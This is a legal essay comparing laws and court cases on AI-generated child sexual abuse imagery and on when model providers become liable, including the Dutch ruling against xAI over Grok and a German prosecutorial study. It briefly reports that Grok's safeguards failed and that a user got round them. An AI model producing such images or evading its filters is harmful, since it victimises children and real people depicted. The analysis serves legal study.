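Canada's Criminal Code bans visual material that shows a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18 in explicit sexual activity, regardless of how it was made. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that "person" includes imaginary people, so the ban covers drawings and fully synthetic images. The Court upheld the possession offence but added two exceptions. One covers written or visual material that the accused created alone and keeps strictly for personal use. The other covers private recordings of lawful sexual activity, such as those a teenage couple might make of themselves.

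Unlike the American right to possess obscene material at home, the Canadian exception for self-created material also applies to the offence of making, which is why it matters for AI. The Canadian judges were thinking of private diaries and sketches. A defendant could argue that he created an image alone because no other person took part. Prosecutors could answer that most of the image was produced by a model that a company had trained on other people's pictures. The prosecution has the better case if the model was trained on abuse images, since the Court wanted to protect private imagination and not a product of real abuse.

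Australia's federal Criminal Code is broader in one respect, because a sexual pose is enough. It covers any representation of a person who is or appears to be under 18, if reasonable people would regard the depiction as offensive in all the circumstances. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales Supreme Court judge upheld a man's convictions over sexual cartoons of child characters from *The Simpsons*, reasoning that a fictional character can be a "person" even when the drawing differs greatly from a real human body. The main federal possession offence applies only if the person obtained the material through a phone or internet service, but state laws also punish possession, so someone who generates an image offline can still be prosecuted under state law.

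Japan's 1999 child pornography law covers photographs, electronic records and other media only if they depict an actual person under 18. When legislators made private possession a crime in 2014, they left out manga, animation and fully synthetic images after publishers and artists objected on free-expression grounds. In 2020, Japan's Supreme Court rejected the appeal of a man who had made computer graphics from old photographs of real children. It held that the law covers a computer image of a real child, even if that child had grown up by the time he made it. Selling or publishing a fully synthetic image can still break Japan's general obscenity law, but simply keeping one cannot.

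### What the treaties require

Japan's law is compatible with its treaty obligations because the treaties let states choose not to ban sexual images of children who do not exist. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime (2001) includes "realistic images representing a minor" in its definition of child pornography, but a state may opt out of that part for distribution as well as possession. The United States joined on the condition that it would apply the provision only as far as its Constitution allows.

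The Lanzarote Convention (2007), also from the Council of Europe, deals specifically with the sexual exploitation of children and gives states less discretion. They may exempt producing and possessing images of a non-existent child, but they must still punish distributing them. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, returns to a looser rule that lets states limit the offence to material showing an existing person. It takes effect only after forty states have ratified it, and even then it won't create a common rule on fully synthetic images.

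EU Directive 2011/93 requires member states to punish the production, distribution and possession of realistic images of a child in sexual conduct. A member state may exempt a person who produces such an image and keeps it for purely private use, provided that there is no risk of dissemination and that nobody used pornographic material showing a real child, or an adult who looks like one, to produce it. The drafters presumably had collages and edited photographs in mind. Read naturally, the second condition might also exclude images generated by a model trained on abuse material. Users would then need to know what was in the training data to be sure they were exempt, and for most models they couldn't find out. The European Commission proposed a replacement for the Directive in February 2024, partly to deal with AI.

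### Why ban an image with no victim?

The Canadian and American supreme courts reached opposite conclusions on much the same arguments about indirect harm, within about a year of each other. The Canadian judges accepted that sexual images of children can distort offenders' beliefs, feed fantasies that lead some of them to offend, and help abusers groom children. They acknowledged that the science was disputed and that some studies suggested such material might serve as a substitute for abuse, but held that Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", not proof. The US Supreme Court required a strong and direct connection. This difference in the standard of proof explains most of the gap between the two countries, and means that better research could change the law much more easily in the United States than in Canada.

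Realistic fakes make extra work for investigators, which is a good reason to ban them but not to ban cartoons. The limits in German law and the EU Directive roughly fit that reason. Countries that also ban obvious drawings must justify doing so by the pictures' use in grooming, their effect on offenders, or a moral claim that they degrade children as a group.

Critics reply that a ban on privately made drawings punishes people for what they imagine. The Canadian exception addresses this objection most directly by protecting a person's private creations while keeping publication illegal. The case for the exception is less convincing for AI images than for pencil sketches, because a generator can produce thousands of realistic pictures with little effort, and these would do serious harm if they leaked.

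Others object to the breadth of the bans. *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013), a review of the British offence's first three years, argues that legislators should narrow it, not widen it as some then proposed. *Freedom of Expression in Cyberspace and the Coroner's and Justice Act 2009* warns that such laws attract little scrutiny because most people are sure they will never be prosecuted under them. Defenders can point to the exemption for classified films, the three conditions and the rule that prosecutions need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The consent rule is a weak safeguard because, according to the CPS, an ordinary Crown Prosecutor can give consent, and telling the police to charge someone counts as giving it.

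In 2012, Sweden's Supreme Court acquitted a manga translator who had sexual drawings of children on his computer. It accepted that the drawings met the statutory definition. But with one exception, they could not be mistaken for real children. The Court held that punishing him for those drawings would be disproportionate because it would restrict free expression more than the law's purpose required. It excused the remaining, more realistic drawing because of his profession. The judgment weakens the case for cartoon bans, but its reasoning offers little help to someone with photorealistic AI images.

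### Criminal jurisdiction over acts abroad

A state normally applies its criminal law to acts committed on its territory. Many states also apply it to some acts their nationals commit abroad, and a few apply it to certain serious offences regardless of who commits them or where. Germany uses all three approaches.

Section 9 of Germany's Criminal Code determines where an offence is committed. As Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain, a user commits the main offence where he acts. Someone who assists him commits the accessory offence both where that person acts and where the main offence happens. German law therefore applies to a foreign developer accused of helping a user in Germany, wherever the servers are. It also applies to a developer who acts in Germany to assist a user abroad, even if the user's act is legal where he lives.

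Section 7 mainly covers acts committed abroad by or against Germans. It allows Germany to prosecute these acts if they are also punishable where they happened, a condition called dual criminality. This rules out many cases about fully synthetic images, because the condition isn't met in countries where such images are legal.

Section 6 has no such condition. It applies German law to certain offences worldwide, even if no German is involved. It lists the paragraphs of section 184b on disseminating, supplying and producing material, but not the paragraph on mere possession. If a user in Brazil generates a fully synthetic image and shows it to nobody, section 6 probably doesn't cover the user's act or the developer's help. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' conclusion that German authorities could possibly prosecute any provider for offences related to CSAM is therefore too broad. German prosecutors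 can also drop cases about conduct abroad, and would have little reason to spend money on one with no link to Germany.

English courts claim jurisdiction over offences that have a "substantial connection" with England and Wales. The CPS says this probably means that either the suspect or the child is in England or Wales. A fully synthetic image has no child to locate, so jurisdiction will usually depend on where the suspect is. Someone in England who downloads an image from a foreign server can be tried in England. Prosecutors can also charge a person in England with encouraging or assisting a sexual offence abroad, if the Attorney General consents.

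Under section 72 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a UK national who makes an indecent pseudo-photograph abroad can be convicted in England even if the act was legal there. A foreign citizen who lives in the UK can be convicted only if the act was also a crime in the country where it took place. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the rule for nationals to companies and associations formed under UK law, but only for its new offence of making or supplying an abuse-image generator, which was not yet in force in August 2026. Once the offence is in force, a UK company could not avoid it by having its staff build the tool overseas. The extension does not cover a company formed in Delaware or Tokyo, which an English court could try only if its conduct had a substantial connection with England.

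### A model released in Japan and misused in Germany

Suppose a Japanese developer in Tokyo publishes an open-weight model and a man in Munich downloads it. He uses it to generate a realistic sexual image of a young child who does not exist, and keeps the image on his laptop.

The user possesses realistic material in Germany, so section 184b applies even though the same act would be legal in Japan. German law also applies to the developer under section 9, because the main offence took place in Munich. To convict the developer, prosecutors would still have to prove assistance and intent, but the developer can't defeat the charge by arguing that publishing the model was legal in Tokyo.

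In practice the case would probably stop there. German courts generally cannot hold a trial without the accused. Japan doesn't extradite its own nationals without a treaty, and it has none with Germany. It also requires dual criminality, which is missing here. The developer would run a real risk only if he travelled, because the police could arrest him at Munich airport, or in another EU country on a European Arrest Warrant. Courts executing such a warrant do not check dual criminality for child pornography offences if the maximum sentence is at least three years.

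A few changes to the facts would alter the result. If the developer were American and the user had altered a photograph of a real child, the user's act would be a crime in both countries, and the developer would lose the easiest argument against extradition. If the developer had an office in Berlin, German police could search it and question the staff. If the developer hosted the model, it could block users in Germany.

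### European civil orders against xAI

Civil courts can act without an arrest, and a Dutch court did so quickly over Grok. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, applied to the Amsterdam District Court on 19 February 2026 for urgent orders against xAI, X Corp. in Texas, and the Irish company that runs X in Europe, and won five weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) called the ruling one of the first in which a judge had considered xAI's responsibility for tools that make such images.

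Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) used different grounds of jurisdiction for different images. Undressing a real person in a picture involves processing that person's data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The GDPR allows people to sue in the country where they live, and xAI's European privacy policy named xAI as the company responsible for Dutch residents' data. The court treated Offlimits itself as the person whose data was involved, which looks open to challenge because the GDPR defines data subjects as human beings.

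The court recognised that a fully synthetic image of a child may involve nobody's personal data. For those images it relied on ordinary Dutch tort law, which allows claims over conduct that violates unwritten standards of proper behaviour. It had jurisdiction over the Irish company because the harm occurred in the Netherlands, and over the two American companies because the claims against all three were closely connected. Dutch courts might still have jurisdiction over a developer with no European affiliate, because Dutch procedural law has a separate ground for harmful events in the Netherlands. The court didn't need to use that ground in this case.

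xAI argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that a court can order a company to stop something without first deciding whether it is liable for it. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it was the right party to prevent unlawful images. This makes an injunction much easier to win than damages or a conviction. The judge added that the companies were plausibly contributing to "a climate of online transgressive behaviour", a reason for intervening that doesn't depend on an identifiable victim.

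The companies' claims about their safeguards badly damaged their case. They told Offlimits on 6 March that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok could still make such images. On 9 March, the day the two sides met, Offlimits used Grok to produce a video undressing a real man, without any check that he had consented. The companies claimed that generating CSAM was impossible, yet also argued that no one could guarantee complete compliance. They had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because they considered such tests illegal. Offlimits had also submitted generated pictures of a girl it said looked about 14. The judge did not decide whether any of them was illegal, but found that they cast doubt on the safeguards. Golunova (2026) stresses in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the companies lost because they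 failed to show that their measures worked. That is a demanding test for any developer, but this was an interim ruling, and a full trial could examine the evidence more closely.

Where the ban applies depends on the type of image. Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026, Dutch original) summarises the ban as covering images of people who live in the Netherlands, and the making and distribution of images there. The ban on undressing people in images therefore protects Dutch residents even if the user is in Texas. The ban on CSAM applies only within the Netherlands, and the judge said that a Dutch court cannot rule on distribution elsewhere of images of fictional people.

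Offlimits (2026) argued that xAI is no longer allowed to offer Grok's undressing function anywhere in the world, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live. The order doesn't go that far, but Offlimits has a good practical point. xAI cannot reliably tell from a photograph whether someone lives in the Netherlands, so the surest way to comply is to block the function for everybody.

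Each company owes €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million, so the penalty stops growing after 100 days. It would be easiest to collect from the Irish company, because EU countries enforce each other's civil judgments with few formalities, though the Dutch court must first fix the final amount of the penalty. American courts are much less willing to enforce foreign penalties and injunctions. A developer with neither assets nor staff in Europe could probably ignore such an order, but it would have to stay out of the European market. No appeal ruling or penalty payment was publicly known by early December 2026. The European Commission also had not finished the investigation of X and Grok that it opened in January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats this delay as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules.

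A similar claim is pending in London. In June 2026 a member of the British Parliament sued xAI in the High Court for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, alleging that users had prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that in July the MP also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" against new images. Her request covers only images of herself, so xAI could comply by blocking one person's likeness, which is far easier than determining who lives in the Netherlands.

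## When supplying a model makes someone party to a user's crime

A criminal court must decide who was to blame for the images, which the Amsterdam judge didn't have to do before ordering xAI to stop. Prosecutors have two ways to convict a provider, meaning anyone who releases a model or runs one for other people. They can argue that the provider itself produced, possessed or distributed an illegal image, or that the user committed the offence and the provider helped, which is accessory liability.

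### Who makes the image?

With a hosted model, the provider's computers generate the picture, send it to the user and often store a copy. The provider's main defence against an American charge is that it did not act knowingly. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court read the federal ban on distributing CSAM to require knowledge both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. A generator works automatically, and usually no employee sees the picture before the user does.

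That defence gets weaker if the provider screens its output. Suppose a filter rates a picture as probable CSAM, but the company has set the threshold for blocking so high that the picture goes through. No court appears to have decided whether an automated warning that nobody read counts as the company's knowledge. A prosecutor would want to know who chose the threshold and why.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that under German law the user is the perpetrator, because he starts the process, and the provider is at most a helper. The user is the only person who decided that this picture should exist, even if a typed sentence is a tiny contribution to a photorealistic picture.

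Grok's public account on X is a harder case because it published the pictures itself. That looks like distribution by the companies if someone there knew what it was posting. The companies knew about the scandal by January 2026, but that doesn't prove they knew of any particular illegal image.

An open-weight model generates the picture on the user's own computer, so the only realistic charge against its developer is assisting the user's crime.

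A provider can be an accessory only if the user committed a crime, and in Germany the user must have committed it intentionally. If a user asks for a picture of an adult and the model returns what looks like a child, the user had no criminal intent, so the provider has not assisted an intentional offence. A model that sexualises children unasked could therefore expose its provider to less accessory liability than one that does so only on request.

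### The German study

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no earlier study of providers' criminal liability when they published theirs in January 2026. Two computer scientists wrote a scenario in which a user deliberately generates CSAM. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's central cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed it, each pair working separately. The computer scientists compared the answers, and the whole group then met to settle the differences. The paper gives only the agreed answers, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues put both original sets online.

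In the baseline scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model that makes realistic images and runs it on his own machine. The developer took state-of-the-art precautions against CSAM during training but has no contact with the model after release. The terms of use don't mention CSAM. The group then varied twelve properties of the model and its release, such as its stated purpose and whether the provider stores what users make.

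The user in the baseline scenario commits the main offence under section 184b of the Criminal Code. The developer could only be an accessory, and probably isn't one because it took precautions. Even a developer who carelessly forgot to install a filter would commit no offence under section 184b, because the section does not cover negligence.

But German law defines intent broadly. Someone acts with conditional intent if they foresee that an offence may result and accept it, even if they would prefer that it didn't. Two developers might both know that people use image models to make CSAM. One releases her model thinking that some users will do this and that it can't be helped. The other has tested her safeguards and honestly trusts that they will work. Only the first has conditional intent, while the second is at most negligent.

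Courts would have to infer either developer's acceptance from what she did. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that technically experienced people, who know how others use these models, can't credibly claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse theirs. That seems fair for someone who releases a model that generates photorealistic images of people with no safeguards, but less fair for someone who tested her model thoroughly, since her expertise may also give her better reasons for confidence.

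### Safeguards, stated purpose and terms of use

The quality of the safeguards matters most. The group thinks a charge of aiding and abetting is unlikely if state-of-the-art moderation reduces the risk of misuse to a level that criminal law tolerates. If the safeguards are missing or outdated, a court may infer that the provider consciously accepted the risk. Nobody has defined "state of the art" for this purpose, and a small company may not be able to afford the safeguards that the largest ones use.

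The group also concluded that the safeguards must be up to date when the user gets access to the model, which means at every request for a hosted model and at the time of download for a downloadable one. A download may come years after the developer published the model, so a researcher who released a carefully filtered model in 2024 and left it in an archive could become an accessory because of a download in 2028.

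This part of the analysis is open to challenge because German law requires intent at the time of the act, and the researcher's act was the upload. To convict her over the later download, prosecutors would have to treat leaving the file online as an omission, which is punishable only if she had a legal duty to prevent the harm. She might have one, since German law can impose such a duty on people who have created a danger, but a court would have to establish it. Even so, the group sensibly advises researchers to avoid putting photorealistic models in archives that don't let them withdraw files.

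The group considers it irrelevant whether a provider advertises a model for furniture catalogues or for pictures of people. But listing nudity among the intended uses can help to prove intent when other circumstances also suggest misuse. It shouldn't be enough on its own, because making nude pictures of imaginary adults is legal. If the stated purpose is CSAM, as it is for some add-on models traded on the dark web, the intent is obvious.

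Surprisingly, a clause in the terms of use that bans CSAM doesn't protect the provider, and prosecutors might use it as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. The clause does show foresight, but it hardly shows acceptance, since people don't normally forbid what they are content to see happen. A ban would count against a provider mainly if the provider did nothing else, for example if it had cheap and effective filters available but relied on a clause that few users read. Dropping the clause to avoid creating evidence would help a provider little, because everyone in the industry knows about the risk anyway.

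Legal duties can create evidence in the same way. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that a proper assessment should identify CSAM as a possible output, which makes it harder for the provider to deny having foreseen it. If the provider skips the assessment, that breach of duty could itself suggest indifference to the result.

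### Storing, sharing and selling the results

A provider that runs a model as a service may learn of misuse, and that knowledge can trigger duties to act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues nevertheless advise providers to keep their models on their own servers so they can still stop misuse after release. This arrangement benefits honest providers, but it makes a provider that sees abuse and does nothing easier to prosecute.

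What the provider does with the finished images can lead to further offences:

- **Storing** users' images does not make the provider liable as long as it doesn't actually know that they include CSAM. Once it knows, it must remove or block the material without delay.
- **Sharing** features can make the provider an accessory to distribution if it knows that users share CSAM through them and allows it. It matters whether the provider publishes the pictures itself or only lets users send each other links.
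- **Selling** users' requests and pictures, for instance as data, can make the provider a principal offender if it knows that the collection contains CSAM, because the provider is then the one distributing it.

The group mentioned two more offences. Germany has a fairly new law against running criminal trading platforms, which might cover a site set up for people to generate and exchange CSAM, though courts have yet to define its limits. A provider that lets minors use a model that can generate pornography might also break the law on protecting young people from harmful media.

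### Who would stand trial

German criminal law applies only to human beings, on the theory that a company cannot consciously decide to break the law. It punishes anyone who intentionally assists an offence, so an engineer who removed a filter knowing what would follow could not avoid liability just because the managing director is responsible for the company. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they conclude that the person legally responsible for the company would face the charge, and not the employees.

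Prosecutors would have to prove intent separately for each accused person. This is difficult in a large company where one team tests the model, another reads the abuse reports, and a director who has seen neither the test results nor the reports approves the release. German authorities can still fine the company itself up to €10 million when one of its leaders commits an intentional crime on its behalf, and can also confiscate the profits. American and French law go further and allow companies to be convicted of crimes.

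In 1998 a Munich court convicted the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary because customers could reach CSAM through its otherwise lawful internet service. The executive received a two-year suspended sentence, but a higher court overturned the conviction the following year. The reversal offers AI providers only limited comfort, since CompuServe carried other people's pictures and did not generate any.

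### Assistance under American law

Section 2 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes anyone who aids or abets a federal crime punishable as a principal. An accomplice to producing obscene images of minors therefore faces the same five-year minimum sentence as the user. German courts, by contrast, must reduce an accessory's sentence.

To convict under section 2, prosecutors must prove that the accused took an active step to help the crime and intended it to happen. In Judge Learned Hand's much-quoted 1938 formula, the helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Two recent unanimous Supreme Court rulings show how hard this is to prove against companies that sell to the public.

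In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and removed too little of its content. The U.S. Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. It found none, because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had at most failed to stop it. The relatives had sued under an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court based its test on the traditional law of aiding and abetting.

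Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the criminal statute itself. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, claiming that they helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers supplying the drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that such sales happened and that the manufacturers knew it, but it still rejected the claim. It explained that an ordinary merchant does not become liable for every misuse of his goods just because he knows that some customers will misuse them.

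Several of Mexico's arguments closely resemble ones that people now make about image models. Mexico complained that the manufacturers produced military-style rifles that cartels liked, and the Court answered that many law-abiding people buy them too. By the same reasoning, a model's ability to produce adult nudity would not show that its developer wanted to help anyone make CSAM. Mexico also complained that criminals could remove the guns' serial numbers, and the Court replied that failing to improve a design in a way that federal law does not require is not assistance. Failing to strengthen a model's weak filter looks very similar. This is the clearest difference from the German study, in which weak safeguards could be enough to prove intent.

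The comparison with guns and social networks is limited because a hosted image model makes the picture when the user asks for it. The companies in *Taamneh* mostly carried what others had posted, so the Court could call their conduct passive. The provider of a hosted model can't easily claim to have been passive. Prosecutors would have little trouble proving that it took an active step, but they would still have to prove intent.

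The Court contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), where it upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy for helping a small-town doctor to deal in morphine. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this one 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, or 300 to 360 times as much of the drug. It used special discounts and high-pressure sales methods to get him to buy more, even after the authorities had warned it that criminal doctors were using it as a supplier. The pharmacy was dealing with a single identifiable customer whose orders made no sense for lawful use.

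### Wilful blindness

A company can't escape liability by making sure it never finds out about a user's crime. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court set two conditions for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable, and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts then treat the defendant as if it knew. Merely failing to investigate carefully is negligence, which doesn't meet this test.

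Wilful blindness is of limited help to prosecutors here because it substitutes only for knowledge, and section 2 also requires an intention to help the crime succeed. Mexico accused the gun makers of a "see-no-evil" approach to their dealers, but the Court treated this as mere indifference. Wilful blindness would be more useful in a case against a provider as principal, where the missing element is often knowledge of what an image shows.

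Two civil lawsuits from November 2026 contain the kind of allegations a prosecutor would look for. Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *Wired* report, the states allege that the companies deliberately kept Grok's safeguards weak to attract users to a lagging product. Virginia claims that they saw "a market opportunity" in sexualised images of real people, including children. The complaints quote safety instructions that told Grok to presume good faith and stated that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean a minor.

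The quoted instructions have an innocent reading, because people often call adult women girls, and some teenagers are 18 or 19. But if Grok applied them to requests for sexual pictures, someone had decided that it should make the image when age was in doubt, which is more active than failing to install a filter. The alleged market opportunity would matter even more if the states can prove it, because a company that wants the business is more than indifferent. No court has yet tested these allegations, and the states are not bringing criminal charges.

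### What *Cox v. Sony* adds

In March 2026 the Supreme Court addressed the same problem in copyright law. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, each identifying a connection that someone had used to copy music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for copying, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

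The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the verdict in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), holding that a service provider is liable for its users' copying only if it intended its service to be used for that purpose. Copyright owners can prove this intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged the copying or that it tailored the service to copying, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the copying and doing too little to stop it is not enough. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) reads this as rejecting the older test, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was sufficient.

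Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that the ruling may have implications for generative AI. Those implications are indirect in criminal cases. The majority was reluctant to extend liability because the Copyright Act doesn't mention helping others to infringe, whereas Congress expressly made aiding and abetting a crime. An ordinary image generator would pass the majority's test since it has many lawful uses, but a model trained specifically to produce CSAM would fail it.

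Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion, which Justice Jackson joined, is closer to criminal law because she applied the traditional rules on aiding and abetting. She agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent. But she pointed out that courts can sometimes infer intent when a person acts knowing that a result is certain or substantially certain. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot someone with it.

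Cox knew far less than the provider of a hosted image model can. It knew that someone had misused a connection, but a whole household or dormitory might share that connection. Cox could not see what people were doing on it, whereas an image provider can have the user's account, the exact prompt and the resulting image.

### Is general awareness enough?

Every large provider of image models knows that some of its users will try to make CSAM. The argument that this knowledge amounts to intent depends on the volume of requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests for CSAM a day and blocks 99.9 percent of them. It will still produce about one illegal picture a day, and its managers can work that out in advance, but they keep the service running because it makes money. If a person who goes ahead despite a practically certain result intends that result, the managers intend the picture. They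 also can't claim to be removed from the crime, as a gun maker can, because their own system handles each request.

If knowing that some users will commit crimes were enough for guilt, a provider with an excellent filter would be as guilty as one that blocks nothing. So would a phone company, which can be certain that criminals will use its network tomorrow. The rule would also penalize providers for testing their models and measuring the failures, because testing gives them more knowledge. Criminal law needs some way to distinguish these companies other than awareness, which they all have.

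English law has already dealt with a version of this dispute. For about thirty years, courts convicted some people as accessories because they had foreseen that a companion might commit a further crime. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court called this a wrong turn. It held that a jury may infer intent from foresight, but that foresight is not the same as intent.

German courts also limit liability for everyday services, so the German position is less severe than conditional intent alone would suggest. Under a line of rulings from the Federal Court of Justice, someone who provides an ordinary service and merely thinks it possible that a customer will use it for a crime is usually not an accessory. That changes if the provider knows that the customer's only aim is criminal, or recognises a risk so high that helping amounts to taking up the cause of someone evidently inclined to offend.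 The rulings should protect a general-purpose provider with decent safeguards, but would not protect the operator of an app that mainly attracts people looking for sexual pictures of children.

Knowing in general that some users will misuse a model is therefore not enough for liability in either country. In Germany, it might be enough for prosecutors to also show that safeguards were poor and the risk was obvious and high. In the United States, they must also show something closer to encouragement, or help for a particular user whom the provider knows to be offending. Suppose a filter flags the same account fifty times, staff read the reports, and the company leaves the account open and offers its owner a cheaper subscription. That case would closely resemble *Direct Sales*, and a German court would readily find the company liable too.

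Legislatures can also require less than intent. In New York, a person commits criminal facilitation by giving the means to commit a crime to someone they believe probably intends to commit one, if this in fact helps that person commit a felony. England's Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting an offence, believing that the offence will happen and that the act will assist it. A provider that expects someone to produce CSAM with its model comes close to meeting that test. It would have a defence if its conduct was reasonable in the circumstances, so the quality of its safeguards would again be central.

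### Prosecutions and investigations so far

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor was publicly known to have charged a developer or executive with a crime for supplying an image model. Some people in the industry have faced charges, but over images they allegedly made themselves. KSL's *AI chief technology officer accused of creating deepfakes of friends and children* describes the arrest of a Utah AI company's co-founder. KSL's *AI technology worker in Utah faces 10 felonies for child sex abuse* reports charges against a man, possibly the same person, over images made with the faces of real children.

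Prosecutors have otherwise focused on ordinary users. WPXI's *Pennsylvania man accused of creating AI-generated child pornography faces federal charges* (2026) reports that a man faced federal charges in June 2026 over images he allegedly created with Grok. Investigators say they found the Grok app on his phone, logged into an account that NCMEC had flagged. Users are easier to prosecute because their own requests usually prove their intent.

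xAI takes the same view of who is responsible. In July it sued a user whom it accuses of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). Suing abusers is some evidence that a company does not accept what they do. It says little about how the company behaved before the scandal. Others want xAI to pay for the harm, including the plaintiffs in a class action against xAI and Stability AI that Huo (2026) describes in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*.

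The French investigation of X has come closest to a criminal case against an AI provider. It began with suspicions that X had manipulated its algorithms and extracted data fraudulently, and prosecutors later widened it to cover Grok. On 3 February 2026, French police and Europol searched X's Paris office (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk Amid AI Chatbot*, 2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

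In May the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges, who investigate serious or complex cases in France. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that she asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI and X Corp., under formal investigation. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing CSAM. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation. Musk denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation politically motivated.

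Formal investigation precedes any trial. The judges need serious or consistent evidence that the person took part in an offence, and they may still drop the case. Complicity in French law means knowingly helping someone to commit an offence, so the prosecutor faces the same difficulty in proving knowledge as her American and German colleagues. She has an advantage that most cases against developers would lack, because X also published the pictures. She can therefore base the charge on distribution without having to prove that supplying a model is a crime.

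In August 2024, French judges placed Pavel Durov, the founder and chief of the messaging service Telegram, under formal investigation on suspicions that included complicity in distributing CSAM. Godard (2026) wrote in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* that, according to unconfirmed reports in August 2026, some magistrates wanted to go further with X and treat it as a co-author of its users' offences. French law punishes accomplices as severely as authors, so the new label alone would not increase the sentence. It would mainly deprive X of the legal protection that hosts have.

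In a book due out on 2 September, Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude (2026) in *Elon Musk*. No decision by the judges was publicly known by early December 2026.

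## Offences of making or supplying an abuse-image generator

An accessory charge requires prosecutors to prove that a user committed a crime and that the supplier meant to help. A generator offence requires neither, because the tool itself is illegal whether or not anyone makes an image with it. The UK enacted one in April 2026, in section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act.

### Why the tool was legal

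Until section 72 takes effect, a person in England can legally keep a model trained specifically to produce abuse images, as long as they make no images with it and keep no illegal training pictures. According to UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025) to the Bill that became the Act, making, sharing and possessing the images were already illegal, and someone who explained to another person how to make them with AI could be prosecuted for encouraging or assisting an offence. But no offence covered producing, possessing, distributing or advertising the model.

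A prosecutor could have tried to argue that the model counts as an image, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 treats stored data as a pseudo-photograph if a computer can convert the data into one. Parliament wrote that rule with image files in mind. An image file always opens as the same picture, whereas a model produces different pictures depending on the request and normally holds no copy of any of them. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a copyright case, the High Court held at first instance that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on, because it did not store them. A criminal court might well have reasoned the same way about abuse images.

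The gap was serious because the people who build these models often aren't the ones who use them. Jess Phillips, a Home Office minister, told a House of Commons committee that offenders sell fine-tuned models to one another for significant profits, according to the official parliamentary record, Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2025). Under a generator offence, the police can act when they find the model on the seller's computer, without having to trace a buyer and prove what he made with it.

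The definition of a generator is the most important part of the offence, because it determines whether the ban also covers tools with many lawful uses. The usual objection to banning tools, that owning one harms nobody, is much stronger when the ban covers such tools. It has little force against a ban limited to models trained on abuse images or on one child's face, since those models have no innocent use.

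### What section 72 prohibits

Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt something "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images", where CSA stands for child sexual abuse. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted for that use, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator". CSA images are indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, and the prohibited images covered by the 2009 Act, such as obscene drawings, so a model adapted to produce cartoons of child abuse is also a generator.

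The government changed the wording in March 2026. An earlier draft made it an offence to "make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply" a generator. Read literally, "adapt" did not cover modifying an ordinary model, because the model wasn't a generator until the modification was finished. Prosecutors could have replied that the person had made a generator, but the new wording avoids the argument.

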